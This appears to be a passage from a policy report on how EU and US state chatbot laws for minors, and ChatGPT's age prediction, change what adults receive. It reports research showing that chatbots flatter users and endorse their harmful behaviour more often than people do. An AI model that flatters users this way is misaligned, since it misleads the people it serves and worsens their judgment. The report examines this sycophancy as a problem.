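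Other findings could lead to changes for adults. In February 2026, the Commission issued findings against TikTok over infinite scroll, autoplay and other features that it thought could harm users in general and minors especially. Similar findings against Facebook and Instagram followed. In November, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026), the Commission told TikTok to change its recommendation feed. If the companies redesign these features for all their European users, the change will be partly a spillover from child protection and partly protection that the Commission intended for adults too.

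The Commission accuses Meta of failing to keep children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram. It called the company's risk assessment "incomplete and arbitrary", according to Sarah K. Meta could respond by strengthening its age checks. Adults would then keep the same features, but some might have to prove their age to use them.

Adults face the most direct burden on pornography sites, where a minor can enter with one click by claiming to be over 18. Urfi reported that the four sites had submitted coordinated commitments and were negotiating further measures. Fines for their past conduct were expected in any case, but their size was undecided. The Commission and the sites both worried that strict checks on the largest sites would drive adults and minors to smaller, less supervised ones. The sites have an interest in making this argument, but it carries more weight because the Commission shares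 the concern.

Member states have also acted under their own laws. Pornhub's owner, Aylo, blocked French visitors in 2025 in protest against France's age check requirement, so adults there lost access to the site along with minors. In June 2026 the EU's Court of Justice allowed France to enforce its rules against companies based in other member states (McGrady, 2026, *European Court Allows France's AV Checks on Foreign Porn Sites*). A service can therefore face a stricter age check in one EU country than Article 28 requires across the EU.

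### When a chatbot falls within the Act

Article 28 applies only to online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store information for their users and disseminate it to the public. A chatbot that writes private replies to one person does not disseminate them to the public. The Act's separate category of online search engines covers services that let users search, in principle, all websites. A standalone chatbot can therefore fall outside both categories, even if many teenagers use it.

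| Type of chatbot | Status under the Act | Does Article 28 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Private conversation only, without web search | Neither platform nor search engine | No |
| Searches the web, as ChatGPT does | Search engine | No |
| Built into a social network | Part of an online platform | Yes |
| Lets users publish their own characters for others | Probably a platform for that part | Probably |

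A companion app like Replika would normally be in the first row, while Grok, the chatbot built into X, is in the third. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* quotes a Commission source as saying that ChatGPT is like a search engine and that the conclusion would have been different if it had been part of a social network. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommendation systems.

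On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million monthly users of its search function in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million. ChatGPT automatically determines when a question calls for a web search, and the Commission described it as a "hybrid service". OpenAI did not contest the description, according to Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*.

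The Act covers ChatGPT as a search engine, so Article 28 and the 2025 guidelines do not apply to it. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI must comply by January 2027 with the additional duties of very large services, which include assessing and reducing negative effects on minors and on users' physical and mental well-being. The Act lists age verification and parental controls among the measures such a service might take.

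This may leave OpenAI with less protection than a social network against demands for age checks. The rule that a company need not process extra data to identify minors covers only duties under Article 28, so OpenAI could not rely on it if the Commission asked for stronger age checks to reduce risks to minors. The GDPR's general limits on collecting data would still apply.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the new duties cover, since many conversations involve no web search. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) say it is still uncertain whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. But OpenAI has to consider risks from "related systems" as well as from search, and they think there is a case for counting the chat function as one. Even if it isn't counted, they argue, the risk assessment allows the Commission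 to examine how the underlying model is designed and used. Under a broad reading of the duties, the Commission could ask OpenAI to justify how ChatGPT talks to a 15-year-old about self-harm, while under a narrow reading it could ask mainly about the answers that ChatGPT draws from the web.

OpenAI had begun rolling out ChatGPT's age prediction worldwide seven months before the designation, so the designation did not cause it. OpenAI could have been preparing to be designated, since it reported 120 million monthly users in the EU in October 2025. But it was also facing lawsuits in the United States over harm to young people, and nothing in the designation specifically requires age prediction.

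### The AI Act and the proposed KIDS Act

The EU's AI Act applies to AI systems whether or not they are part of a platform, so it also covers companion apps that the DSA doesn't cover. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(b) has banned systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age (young or old), disability, or social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour, or is meant to, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

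A chatbot that used a lonely 13-year-old's attachment to talk them out of seeking help for self-harm might meet these conditions, but one that merely flirts with an adult or becomes a teenager's favourite evening activity probably would not. The ban doesn't require companies to check ages or set particular defaults. Roeingh (2026) notes in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that legislators did not write the Act with people's relationships with chatbots in mind.

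The European Commission proposed more direct rules on 17 September 2026. Its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* aims to protect minors from risky digital services and AI systems. It would ban children under 13 from social media and require online services and app stores to introduce age assurance. Companies would have to disable AI companions and chatbots by default for minors, Xinhua reported. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

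The proposal would also require companies offering AI companions accessible to minors to avoid simulating personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh reports that the same duty would apply to "general conversational chatbots", so it could cover ChatGPT conversations whether or not they involve a search. He asks where engagement ends and dependency begins, and how a company could test for harm that may appear only over time.

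The effect on adults would depend on what the final text means by "accessible to minors". If a company could meet the duty by reliably separating minors from adults, it could keep a warmer companion for adults. If the duty covered the whole service as long as any minors could get in, the company would have to exclude them or make the companion less intimate for everyone. Under the off-by-default rule, a company that did not know a user's age might keep the chatbot switched off until the user proved they were an adult. This would restrict adults much more than a teenage version with some topics removed.

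Some critics would prefer protections that don't end at a set age. Simeon de Brouwer of the digital rights group EDRi told the Associated Press that the plan for social media "merely delays" young people's exposure to harm and leaves the platforms' business model unchanged. *EU chief proposes bloc-wide social media ban for kids under 13* (McNeil and Chan, 2026) also reports that the member states could take years to debate and vote on the proposal. The proposal needs approval from both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and either could change the chatbot rules before they become law.

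## California, New York and Colorado: the chatbot laws of 2025 and 2026

The EU has only proposed rules on chatbots and minors, but several American states have passed theirs. These laws regulate what a chatbot says far more directly than data protection law or the design codes do. The state laws differ mainly in what a company must do when it does not know a user's age.

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. In *Adam's Law*, an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, Eichen and Leong (2026) point out that this definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not on how its maker markets it. It probably covers some general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps. The law exempts customer service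 bots, certain video game bots and stand-alone voice assistants.

### Duties to everyone and duties to known minors

SB 243 gives all users two main protections. If the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human, the operator (the company that offers it) must make clear that it is not. The operator also may not let the chatbot talk to anyone unless it has a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. It must publish the details of this protocol and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

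Three further duties apply only to users the operator knows to be minors, according to *SB 1119* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that later amended SB 243. The operator must tell these users that they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual damages, whichever is greater.

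Adults may notice the suicide protocol. A user of any age who mentions suicidal thoughts should get a crisis line number. The statute makes no exception for a novelist drafting a suicide scene, so each operator has to decide how its protocol treats fiction. The protocol is only partly a spillover from youth protection, because the legislature chose to protect adults too. The three duties to known minors don't change the defaults for adults. But because these duties apply only when an operator knows a user is a minor, they also gave operators a reason not to ask about age.

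### The choice in Adam's Law

SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, removes that reason. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2025 but promised to build on SB 243, and OpenAI and Common Sense Media had since halted a ballot measure on the subject. The Senate passed SB 1119 by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. His family alleges that his conversations with ChatGPT led to his death.

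GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the final text. Section 21811 requires an operator to either determine a user's age or apply the main protections for children to all users. The UK Children's Code and California's design code impose the same kind of duty for data and settings, and Adam's Law extends it to conversation.

If an operator chose to protect everyone, an adult would start with these settings:

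- no persistent memory, so the chatbot would not draw on earlier conversations
- no push notifications
- no more than one hour in a single continuous session
- no more than two hours a day across all the operator's companion chatbots

Only a parent can change these settings for a child. An operator that applies them to everyone may change them for a user only if it has "actual knowledge the user is not a child".

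The operator would also have to take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from:

- expressing or simulating romantic interest in the user
- claiming to be human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion
- claiming to understand the user because of a special relationship
- encouraging the user to rely on it for emotional support
- using praise or flattery out of proportion to the context
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the user needs to return often
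- asking for gifts or purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going
- trying to diagnose or treat a health problem, unless it is a regulated medical device
- encouraging self-harm, disordered eating, or the use of narcotics or alcohol

Some of these limits suit adults badly. Recommending a wine for dinner might count as encouraging the consumption of alcohol, and suggesting why a 50-year-old's knee hurts might count as attempting a diagnosis. Most adults would benefit from other protections, which would bar the operator from selling personal information gathered through the chatbot or using people's conversations to target advertising at them. The operator could still show adverts related to products that came up in the current session.

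The law lets adults who prove their age restore the settings, but it has no such exception for the limits on conversation. Read literally, it means that an operator that chose to protect all users as children could restore memory for a 40-year-old who had proved their age, but could not let the chatbot flirt with them. To allow that, the operator would have to determine users' ages instead. The law does not make clear whether an operator may combine the two options by determining some users' ages and protecting the rest as children. If operators may do this, only adults of unknown age would get the children's chatbot.

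Operators may give 16- and 17-year-olds persistent memory by default if they have effective controls to keep it from weakening the chatbot's safety measures. The law also does not specify whether this exception covers users of unknown age, so a cautious operator would apply the stricter rule for younger children to them.

The bill's sponsors seem to have expected most operators to check ages. Their press release, *A Victory for Children* (California State Senate), lists "mandatory age assurance" among the requirements and doesn't mention the alternative of protecting all users.

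### Age signals, browsers and adults-only services

For apps, the age information will come mostly from the phone. California's Digital Age Assurance Act requires operating systems to collect a user's age at account setup. The operating system and the app store then send the app a signal that places the user in one of four groups: children under 13, those aged 13 to 15, those aged 16 or 17, and adults. Eichen and Leong explain that a developer must request this signal when a user downloads and launches the app. The law then treats the developer as actually knowing the user's age range.

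An operator with an app therefore receives the information even if it doesn't want it, so it has little reason to treat all its app users as children. Most adults with their own phone would keep the adult chatbot without doing anything. But the operator can still misjudge a user's age on a shared device, and an adult who uses a tablet set up for a child may get the child's version.

Many people use chatbots in a web browser, where the signal may not be available. The operator must then meet the standard in SB 976, California's law on addictive feeds, which requires it to have "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor". California's Attorney General proposed rules for this in May 2026 and was due to complete them by the end of the year. The proposed rules permit facial analysis, government identification and cryptographic methods that reveal only whether someone is a minor, but not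 self-declaration or an age limit stated only in the terms of service. Eichen and Leong do not list predicting age from behaviour, the method ChatGPT uses, among the permitted techniques.

The same adult could therefore open a chatbot on a phone without noticing any age check, then be asked for a face scan on a laptop. Linking the browser session to an account that already has an age signal would avoid the second check, but would give people another reason to stay logged in.

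An operator may also exclude minors altogether. It must still determine users' ages and publish how it does so, but most of the other duties in Adam's Law do not apply. Adults who pass the check keep romance, memory and unlimited sessions, while teenagers lose the service. Replika already describes itself as adults-only, but in 2025 it was still using self-declared birth dates, which would not meet the proposed Californian standard for browsers.

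### Start dates and penalties

Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and repeals SB 243's duties to known minors that day. The replacement settings, conversation limits and data restrictions do not start until 1 July. The text therefore seems to leave six months in which neither the old protections for known minors nor the new ones apply, although the disclosure duty and suicide protocol for all users remain.

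The duty in section 21811 has no delayed start, so from January operators will have to either determine users' ages or give everyone the children's protections. The sections that contain those protections will not be in operation until July. An operator could argue that giving everyone the protections requires nothing of it before then, so adults may see little change until July.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one, twice the maximum penalties in California's design code. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, can also sue for damages if the operator violated certain duties, including those on crisis support, default settings and harmful conversation. A claim for emotional harm requires serious distress.

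In the earlier cost comparison, the large company gave everyone the children's version once the expected cost per missed minor exceeded $92. A 2% chance of the negligence penalty would exceed that amount. But the age signal makes checks cheaper, and adults would lose more from a children's chatbot without memory or long sessions than from a few privacy settings.

Suppose the signal cuts the fixed cost of two versions from $500,000 to $50,000 and removes the cost of each check, while an adult's loss from the children's version rises from $2 to $10. If error rates stay the same, separate versions remain cheaper until liability reaches about $790 per missed minor, or a 16% chance of the full negligence penalty. These figures are again invented, but they suggest that large companies with apps will usually separate adults from children. An operator that relied on a wrong signal could also argue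 that it had complied with section 21811. Small services used mainly through a browser are more likely to give everyone the children's chatbot.

Operators must also assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially modified chatbot, and take measures to reduce them. Independent audits begin by January 2029, but operators with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. The exemption does not cover the age duty, so small companies must still make the choice most likely to change adults' defaults.

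### New York's twelve features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final print, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), prohibits an operator from providing any of twelve "unsafe" features to a user unless it has used an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. Although the law defines a "covered minor" as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18, an operator gains nothing by not knowing a user's age, because it must check before it provides the features.

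New York's law also covers more products than California's. It applies to generative AI systems that hold a conversation and give "ongoing, adaptive responses", whether or not they can meet social needs. It exempts systems that a business uses internally. It also exempts customer service bots and tools for research, efficiency or technical help, provided they cannot respond on other topics. A general-purpose chatbot that helps with spreadsheets but can also discuss a user's divorce would be covered.

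The table compares what an adult would get under California's universal option with what an adult in New York would get before an age check.

| Subject | California, if the operator protects everyone | New York, before an age check |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | No use of earlier conversations | No use of health or personal details from a previous session or from more than 12 hours earlier |
| Emotions | No claim to be human, sentient or capable of emotion | No suggestion that it is human, alive or has human emotions |
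| Relationship | No romantic interest or claim of a special relationship | No suggestion of a personal or professional relationship, or of being an authority figure |
| Opinions | No specific limit | Nothing framed as a personal opinion or emotional appeal |
| Flattery | None out of proportion to the context | None |
| User's feelings | No specific limit on questions | No unprompted questions beyond a direct response |
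| Sexual content | Nothing obscene | Nothing sexually explicit |
| Time | One hour a session, two hours a day | No limit |

The remaining five features cover deception about whether the chatbot is a machine, promotion of suicide or drug abuse, encouragement of secrecy or isolation, outputs that put engagement above safety, and any other simulation of companionship that the Attorney General identifies in regulations.

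New York's list limits ordinary conversation more than California's does. If an adult who had not passed an age check asked which of two novels the chatbot preferred, it could compare them but not give an answer framed as its own opinion. The ban on suggesting that it is a human character, real or fictional, could prevent it from playing Hamlet. It might also be unable to play the interviewer for someone preparing for a job interview, because that could imply a professional relationship. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told IAPP that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

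Adults can avoid all these limits by passing an age check. The Attorney General may set the approved methods by regulation. Until those regulations take effect, operators must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator. Operators may accept a stated age without proof only when the user claims to be a minor. They must delete the evidence immediately after the check, unless another law requires them to keep it. These rules reduce the loss of privacy and help adults without a driving licence, but they don't help adults who refuse every kind of check.

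New York's penalty is up to $25,000 per violation, and an operator breaks the law simply by providing a prohibited feature to an adult whose age it has not checked. Under California's law, known as Adam's Law, fines depend on the number of affected children. Suppose a chatbot flatters 1,000 unchecked users, of whom 100 are children. If a court counted one violation per user, the maximum penalty in New York would be $25 million. In California, the maximum fine for one negligent violation affecting those 100 children would be $500,000.

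The New York Attorney General can also ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it. Losing a model could cost an AI company far more than a fine, so operators have a stronger reason to restrict any New York user whose age they have not established. The law does not cover users physically outside the state, so an operator may confine its changes to New York.

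### Colorado and the other states

Colorado's 2026 law requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, according to Eichen and Leong. Draft rules published in August by the state's Attorney General suggest that largely the same techniques will satisfy both Colorado and California. A company that builds an age check for Colorado would have most of what it needs for California, and less reason to treat all Californian adults as children.

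| Law | Who is covered | What triggers the duties | If the user's age is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Companion chatbots, probably including some general-purpose ones | For the duties to minors, knowledge that the user is a minor | Only the duties to all users apply |
| California, SB 1119 | The same, except chatbots offered solely for college or workplace use | Offering the chatbot triggers the age duty; most other duties apply only if children may use it | The operator must determine age or protect all users as children |
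| New York, S9051B | Most conversational generative AI, with narrow exemptions | Providing any of the twelve features | The operator must withhold those features |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Any publicly available conversational AI service | Offering the service | The operator must estimate age |

Many other states have kept a knowledge standard, under which the duties begin when the operator knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor. These laws will have more effect if companies receive age signals from phones, because an operator that receives a signal can no longer claim not to know the user's age. LaCasse counted 12 states with some form of chatbot safety law by July 2026, though the article misidentifies California's SB 1119 as SB 3001, which is a Hawaii law.

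### What critics and sponsors disagree about

Business critics argue that the new laws force adults to prove their age. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State objected that New York's bill would require all users to pass an age check before using standard AI functions. The Council was commenting on an earlier version, but the final version kept the provision. An operator can avoid the check by removing the twelve features, so the law does not bar unverified adults from using chatbots. But the features include giving opinions and asking a friendly question about how someone feels, so the objection is stronger than it would be if the law covered only sexual role-play.

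The think tank ITIF agrees that age checks for all users are a mistake. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) recommends a "child flag" that parents could switch on in a device's settings. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content if it was on. As with California's age signal, a parent would set the flag once for the whole device, but everyone without the flag would be treated as an adult. The disagreement is therefore mostly about who should bear the risk when a user's age is unknown. ITIF's plan would give the adult chatbot to a child whose parents never found the setting, while the California and New York laws may give the children's version to an adult who won't prove their age.

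Ambrose also opposes time limits and warns against making a scapegoat of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter their users. Some evidence on sycophancy goes against her. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited research by Stanford computer scientists in which AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. A single conversation with a sycophantic AI also made participants less willing to take responsibility in a conflict and more convinced that they were right. The research did not present this as a problem only for children, so some adults could benefit from a limit on flattery. They might not welcome it, because users also trusted the sycophantic systems more and wanted to use them again. The analysis contains no comparable support for a two-hour limit on adults.

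The California bill's sponsors changed it to address some of the industry's complaints. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had called the June draft too prescriptive, the trade group TechNet complained that it overlapped with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network warned of disproportionate costs for start-ups. The final law repeals the overlapping duties to known minors, requires audits every two years instead of annually, and delays them for smaller companies. However, its rules on conversation seem to have become stricter. The final law limits romantic interest and encouraging emotional reliance, and the committee's summary of the June draft does not include those limits.

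McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies have also tried to narrow these laws before they pass by seeking exemptions for some of their key products. An exemption keeps the law from changing the defaults for adults, but it also leaves children who use those products without the law's protection.

The sponsors mostly defend the laws by citing harm to children. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's bill, acknowledged significant opposition from technology and business groups but said lawmakers had to act to prevent deaths like Raine's, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Hochul said minors would lose access to chatbots that pretend to be their friends, boyfriends or girlfriends. In California, Assemblymember Buffy Wicks said the sponsors had negotiated for months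 with those affected while keeping the essential safeguards. The sponsors' press release described the age signal as "privacy protective".

That description answers part of the privacy objection for app users, since an age bracket reveals much less than a passport. It is less convincing for browser users, who may have to provide a face scan or a document. The sponsors' case for restricting minors' chatbots doesn't settle how chatbots should treat unverified adults. That depends on how many children would otherwise pass for adults and how many adults would refuse a check, and neither side has offered figures for chatbots.

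### Federal bills and pre-emption

Congress could override these state rules with a federal law on the same subject, which is known as pre-emption. President Donald Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that many had done so anyway.

In June 2026, a bipartisan group in the House proposed a framework that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Within a week, the White House was negotiating with Congress, offering to support the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age verification and a law against unauthorised digital replicas of people in return for blocking state AI laws. Free speech groups objected (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*).

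The effect of pre-emption on adults would depend on what replaced the state laws. If Congress blocked them and required protections only for known minors, a chatbot could again treat a user of unknown age as an adult. If Congress adopted the White House's trade, adults in every state might face age checks, including in states that now require none.

Senators have also introduced several bills specifically about chatbots and children:

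- The CHATBOT Act, which Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, would let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and turn off rewards and notifications.
- The SAFE KIDS Act, from John Curtis and Adam Schiff in June, would create a federal framework for child safety, privacy and parental control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).
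- A July bill from Andy Kim and Jon Husted would require parental safeguards and bar chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children, as News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reported.

The CHATBOT Act relies on parents more than the state laws do. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Mullin (2026) objects in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* that it would impose a single federal model of parental control. Ambrose considers the bill flawed but approves of its emphasis on parents. Such controls need not affect adults unless the company can't tell which accounts belong to teenagers.

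The House passed a child safety package on 29 June 2026, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported that differences with the Senate made its future unclear. On 5 August a Senate committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act, according to Hagen's *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026). It was one of four bills the committee advanced that day to protect children from addictive design and AI chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* noted that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

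Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reported that in mid-November some senators still hoped to attach online safety measures to the annual defence bill. Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers of the next Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe the incoming majority as eager to investigate technology companies, which may make it less willing to block state laws without strong federal rules in their place.

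States are also using laws that predate chatbots. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). No federal law overriding the state chatbot laws appears to have passed by early December. Unless that changes or a court intervenes, New York's restrictions and California's age duty will take effect on 1 January 2027.

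## How ChatGPT decides who is treated as a teenager

OpenAI promised to sort ChatGPT's users by age on 16 September 2025, about a year before California's Adam's Law and New York's chatbot law. It cited no legal duty in either of the two statements it published that day, but PiunikaWeb noted that the measures followed lawsuits by families who blamed ChatGPT for teenagers' deaths. According to *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), an audit of age checks in chatbots, in 2025 the FTC also began asking seven chatbot companies, including OpenAI, how they protected children. The threat of liability therefore probably influenced the sorting system more than any statute did.

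### From a stated age to a selfie

ChatGPT starts with the age a user gives. Anyone who says they are between 13 and 17 goes straight into ChatGPT for Teens, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), which announced that version on 18 August. Someone who gives an adult date of birth starts in the adult version, but ChatGPT can later treat them as a teenager based on its age prediction model.

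When age prediction launched in January 2026, OpenAI listed its signals as the age of the account, the times of day its owner is usually active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. The current help page also mentions the general topics a user talks about. OpenAI doesn't disclose how much each signal counts. TechRadar inferred that new accounts, late-night use and questions about subjects that interest teenagers could all lead the system to mistake an adult for a teenager. If so, a teacher who plans lessons at midnight would be more likely than most adults to be misclassified.

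If the model predicts that the owner may be under 18, ChatGPT switches the account to the teenage version and sends an email and a prompt to verify their age. The account stays open, and the user can usually carry on in the teenage version without verifying. However, according to the help page, users who see "a separate required age-verification notice" should follow the instructions and meet any deadline, so verification is compulsory for some accounts. The page does not specify which ones.

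An adult whom ChatGPT treats as a teenager can change this by signing in and verifying their age with Persona, an outside firm. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a photo of a government identity document, or both. If it receives both, it checks the date of birth and compares the selfie with the photo on the document. Users may cover the document's number.

OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once Persona has verified the user's age. The help page lists no other sure way to avoid prediction, so an adult who doesn't want a model to guess their age from their habits has to show their face or a document to another company. They can email an objection instead, but OpenAI doesn't promise to act on it.

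Accounts can also move from the teenage version to the adult one. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* describes automatic moves, which OpenAI is introducing gradually, with about a week's notice and a reminder. Some adults wrongly treated as teenagers could get the adult version this way without taking a selfie, if a later prediction puts them at 18 or over. The notice gives a teenager time to object to a mistake, which matters because the move also ends any link to a parent's account. The help page mentions no advance notice for an adult who is about to be moved to the teenage version.

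### The promise about doubtful cases

In September 2025 OpenAI said that if it was not confident about someone's age, or had incomplete information, it would default to the under-18 experience and let adults prove their age. The company's chief executive made the same commitment in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025). OpenAI repeated the commitment when it added protections for teenagers to its Model Spec, while age prediction was still in early rollout.

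The January announcement was vaguer: OpenAI promised "a safer experience" in cases of doubt, which need not mean the full teenage version. A November 2026 copy of OpenAI's page for parents, *Strong safety protections with ChatGPT for Teens*, uses the same phrase and says that adults get the adult version by default if the system estimates that they are "likely an adult".

Tests suggest that OpenAI doesn't apply the original promise literally. Doing so would put almost every new account in the teenage version, because a new account has no history to base a prediction on. Fowler reported that testers at Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute sent about 1,000 prompts in a week from accounts registered to adults. They wrote about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually said repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in a reply but never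 switched the accounts to the teenage version. Constantin described the same result over many days of testing.

A stated adult birth date therefore seems to outweigh a good deal of contrary evidence, at least at first. This helps new adult users, who get the adult version without a check, but it also lets a teenager avoid the protections for a week or more by lying once about their age.

The chat model itself can often tell a user's age. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* tested ChatGPT and four other chatbots in 1,050 experiments between December 2025 and January 2026. The researchers wrote prompts in the style of children aged 5 to 11, then asked each chatbot to estimate the user's age. When the prompts stated an age or school grade, the chatbots were right 93% to 99% of the time. When the prompts only hinted at it, for example through a sum or a favourite television programme, accuracy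 rose from 19% to 42% as the conversation went on. None of the chatbots blocked a user it had identified as a child, although their makers' policies generally barred under-13s.

The audit didn't test OpenAI's age prediction model, which is separate from the model that writes the replies. Its results suggest that topics alone are weak evidence of age and explicit statements are strong evidence. OpenAI could connect the two systems so that a statement such as "I am 13" triggered a check. Adults might also write that sentence in a story or when asking a question on a child's behalf, so it would be better to ask for proof of age than to switch the account immediately.

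### People who do not log in

Age prediction relies mainly on an account's history, so it has little data to use when someone uses ChatGPT without logging in. OpenAI's Teen Safety Blueprint, a policy document that predates the January launch, places these users in the under-18 experience and acknowledges that this may hinder some adults.

It is unclear whether OpenAI still does this. Its current help page on age prediction covers only accounts. When ChatGPT for Teens launched, Torney and Radesky wrote in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that outsiders did not know how well OpenAI could detect logged-out teenagers. They also asked whether a frustrated pupil could log out to get the homework answer that the teenage version had withheld. If so, logged-out users would get at most some of the teenage protections.

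If the Blueprint's policy still applies, adults can't get the adult version of ChatGPT anonymously, because Persona's check begins with signing in. The account they need lets OpenAI connect their conversations and predict their age. People who avoid accounts to protect their privacy therefore have to give up that privacy or go without the adult version.

### The one published error rate

The only public error rate concerns minors. Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI*, summarised a Wall Street Journal report of March 2026 that the system had classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* repeated the Journal's figure and added that about 100 million teenagers used ChatGPT each week. If the error rate applied to all of them, 12 million minors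 would be in the adult version. The figure caused alarm partly because OpenAI was then planning an erotic "adult mode", which it has since shelved.

OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof. The 12% figure is hard to judge without knowing how OpenAI measured it. It applied to the system "at one point", so it may be out of date. The reports omit which ages the test covered and how much history each account had, and 17-year-olds are surely harder to identify than 13-year-olds. The wording of a test can matter too. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) found that a model's yes-or-no answer to a question about a speaker's age may be inconsistent with the age it gives when asked directly.

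The rate could also be much higher for minors who lie about their age. All the accounts registered as adult in Fowler's test were still treated as adult, though a week-long test with a few people can't establish a rate for millions of teenagers.

OpenAI does not appear to have published how often adults are misclassified as minors, so nobody outside the company can work out how many adults are in the teenage version. Assumed error rates can at least show how large the number might be.

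### How many adults a small error restricts

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by late September 2026, according to ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). If 100 million of them are minors, 1.1 billion are adults. The table also includes a smaller service with 700 million adults and 100 million minors. In both cases, the system misses 12% of minors and places the other 88 million in teen mode.

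| Adults wrongly restricted | Of 700 million adults | Adults' share of teen mode | Of 1.1 billion adults | Adults' share of teen mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 million | 7% | 11 million | 11% |
| 2% | 14 million | 14% | 22 million | 20% |
| 5% | 35 million | 28% | 55 million | 38% |
| 8% | 56 million | 39% | 88 million | 50% |

Because adults outnumber minors by eleven to one, even a low error rate puts many adults in teen mode. If the error rate were 8%, about half the accounts in teen mode would belong to adults. The example of the smaller service shows that this share grows as a chatbot attracts more adults, even if its age prediction gets no worse.

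The figure of 100 million minors dates from around March, when ChatGPT had fewer users. If the number of minors has grown at the same rate as total users since February, there are now about 133 million. With a 5% error rate, adults would then make up about 31% of users in teen mode instead of 38%.

These figures also count adults before any of them prove their age. If half of the 55 million in the third row proved theirs by giving Persona a selfie or a document, they would get the adult version back, and 27.5 million would remain restricted.

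### Why catching more minors restricts more adults

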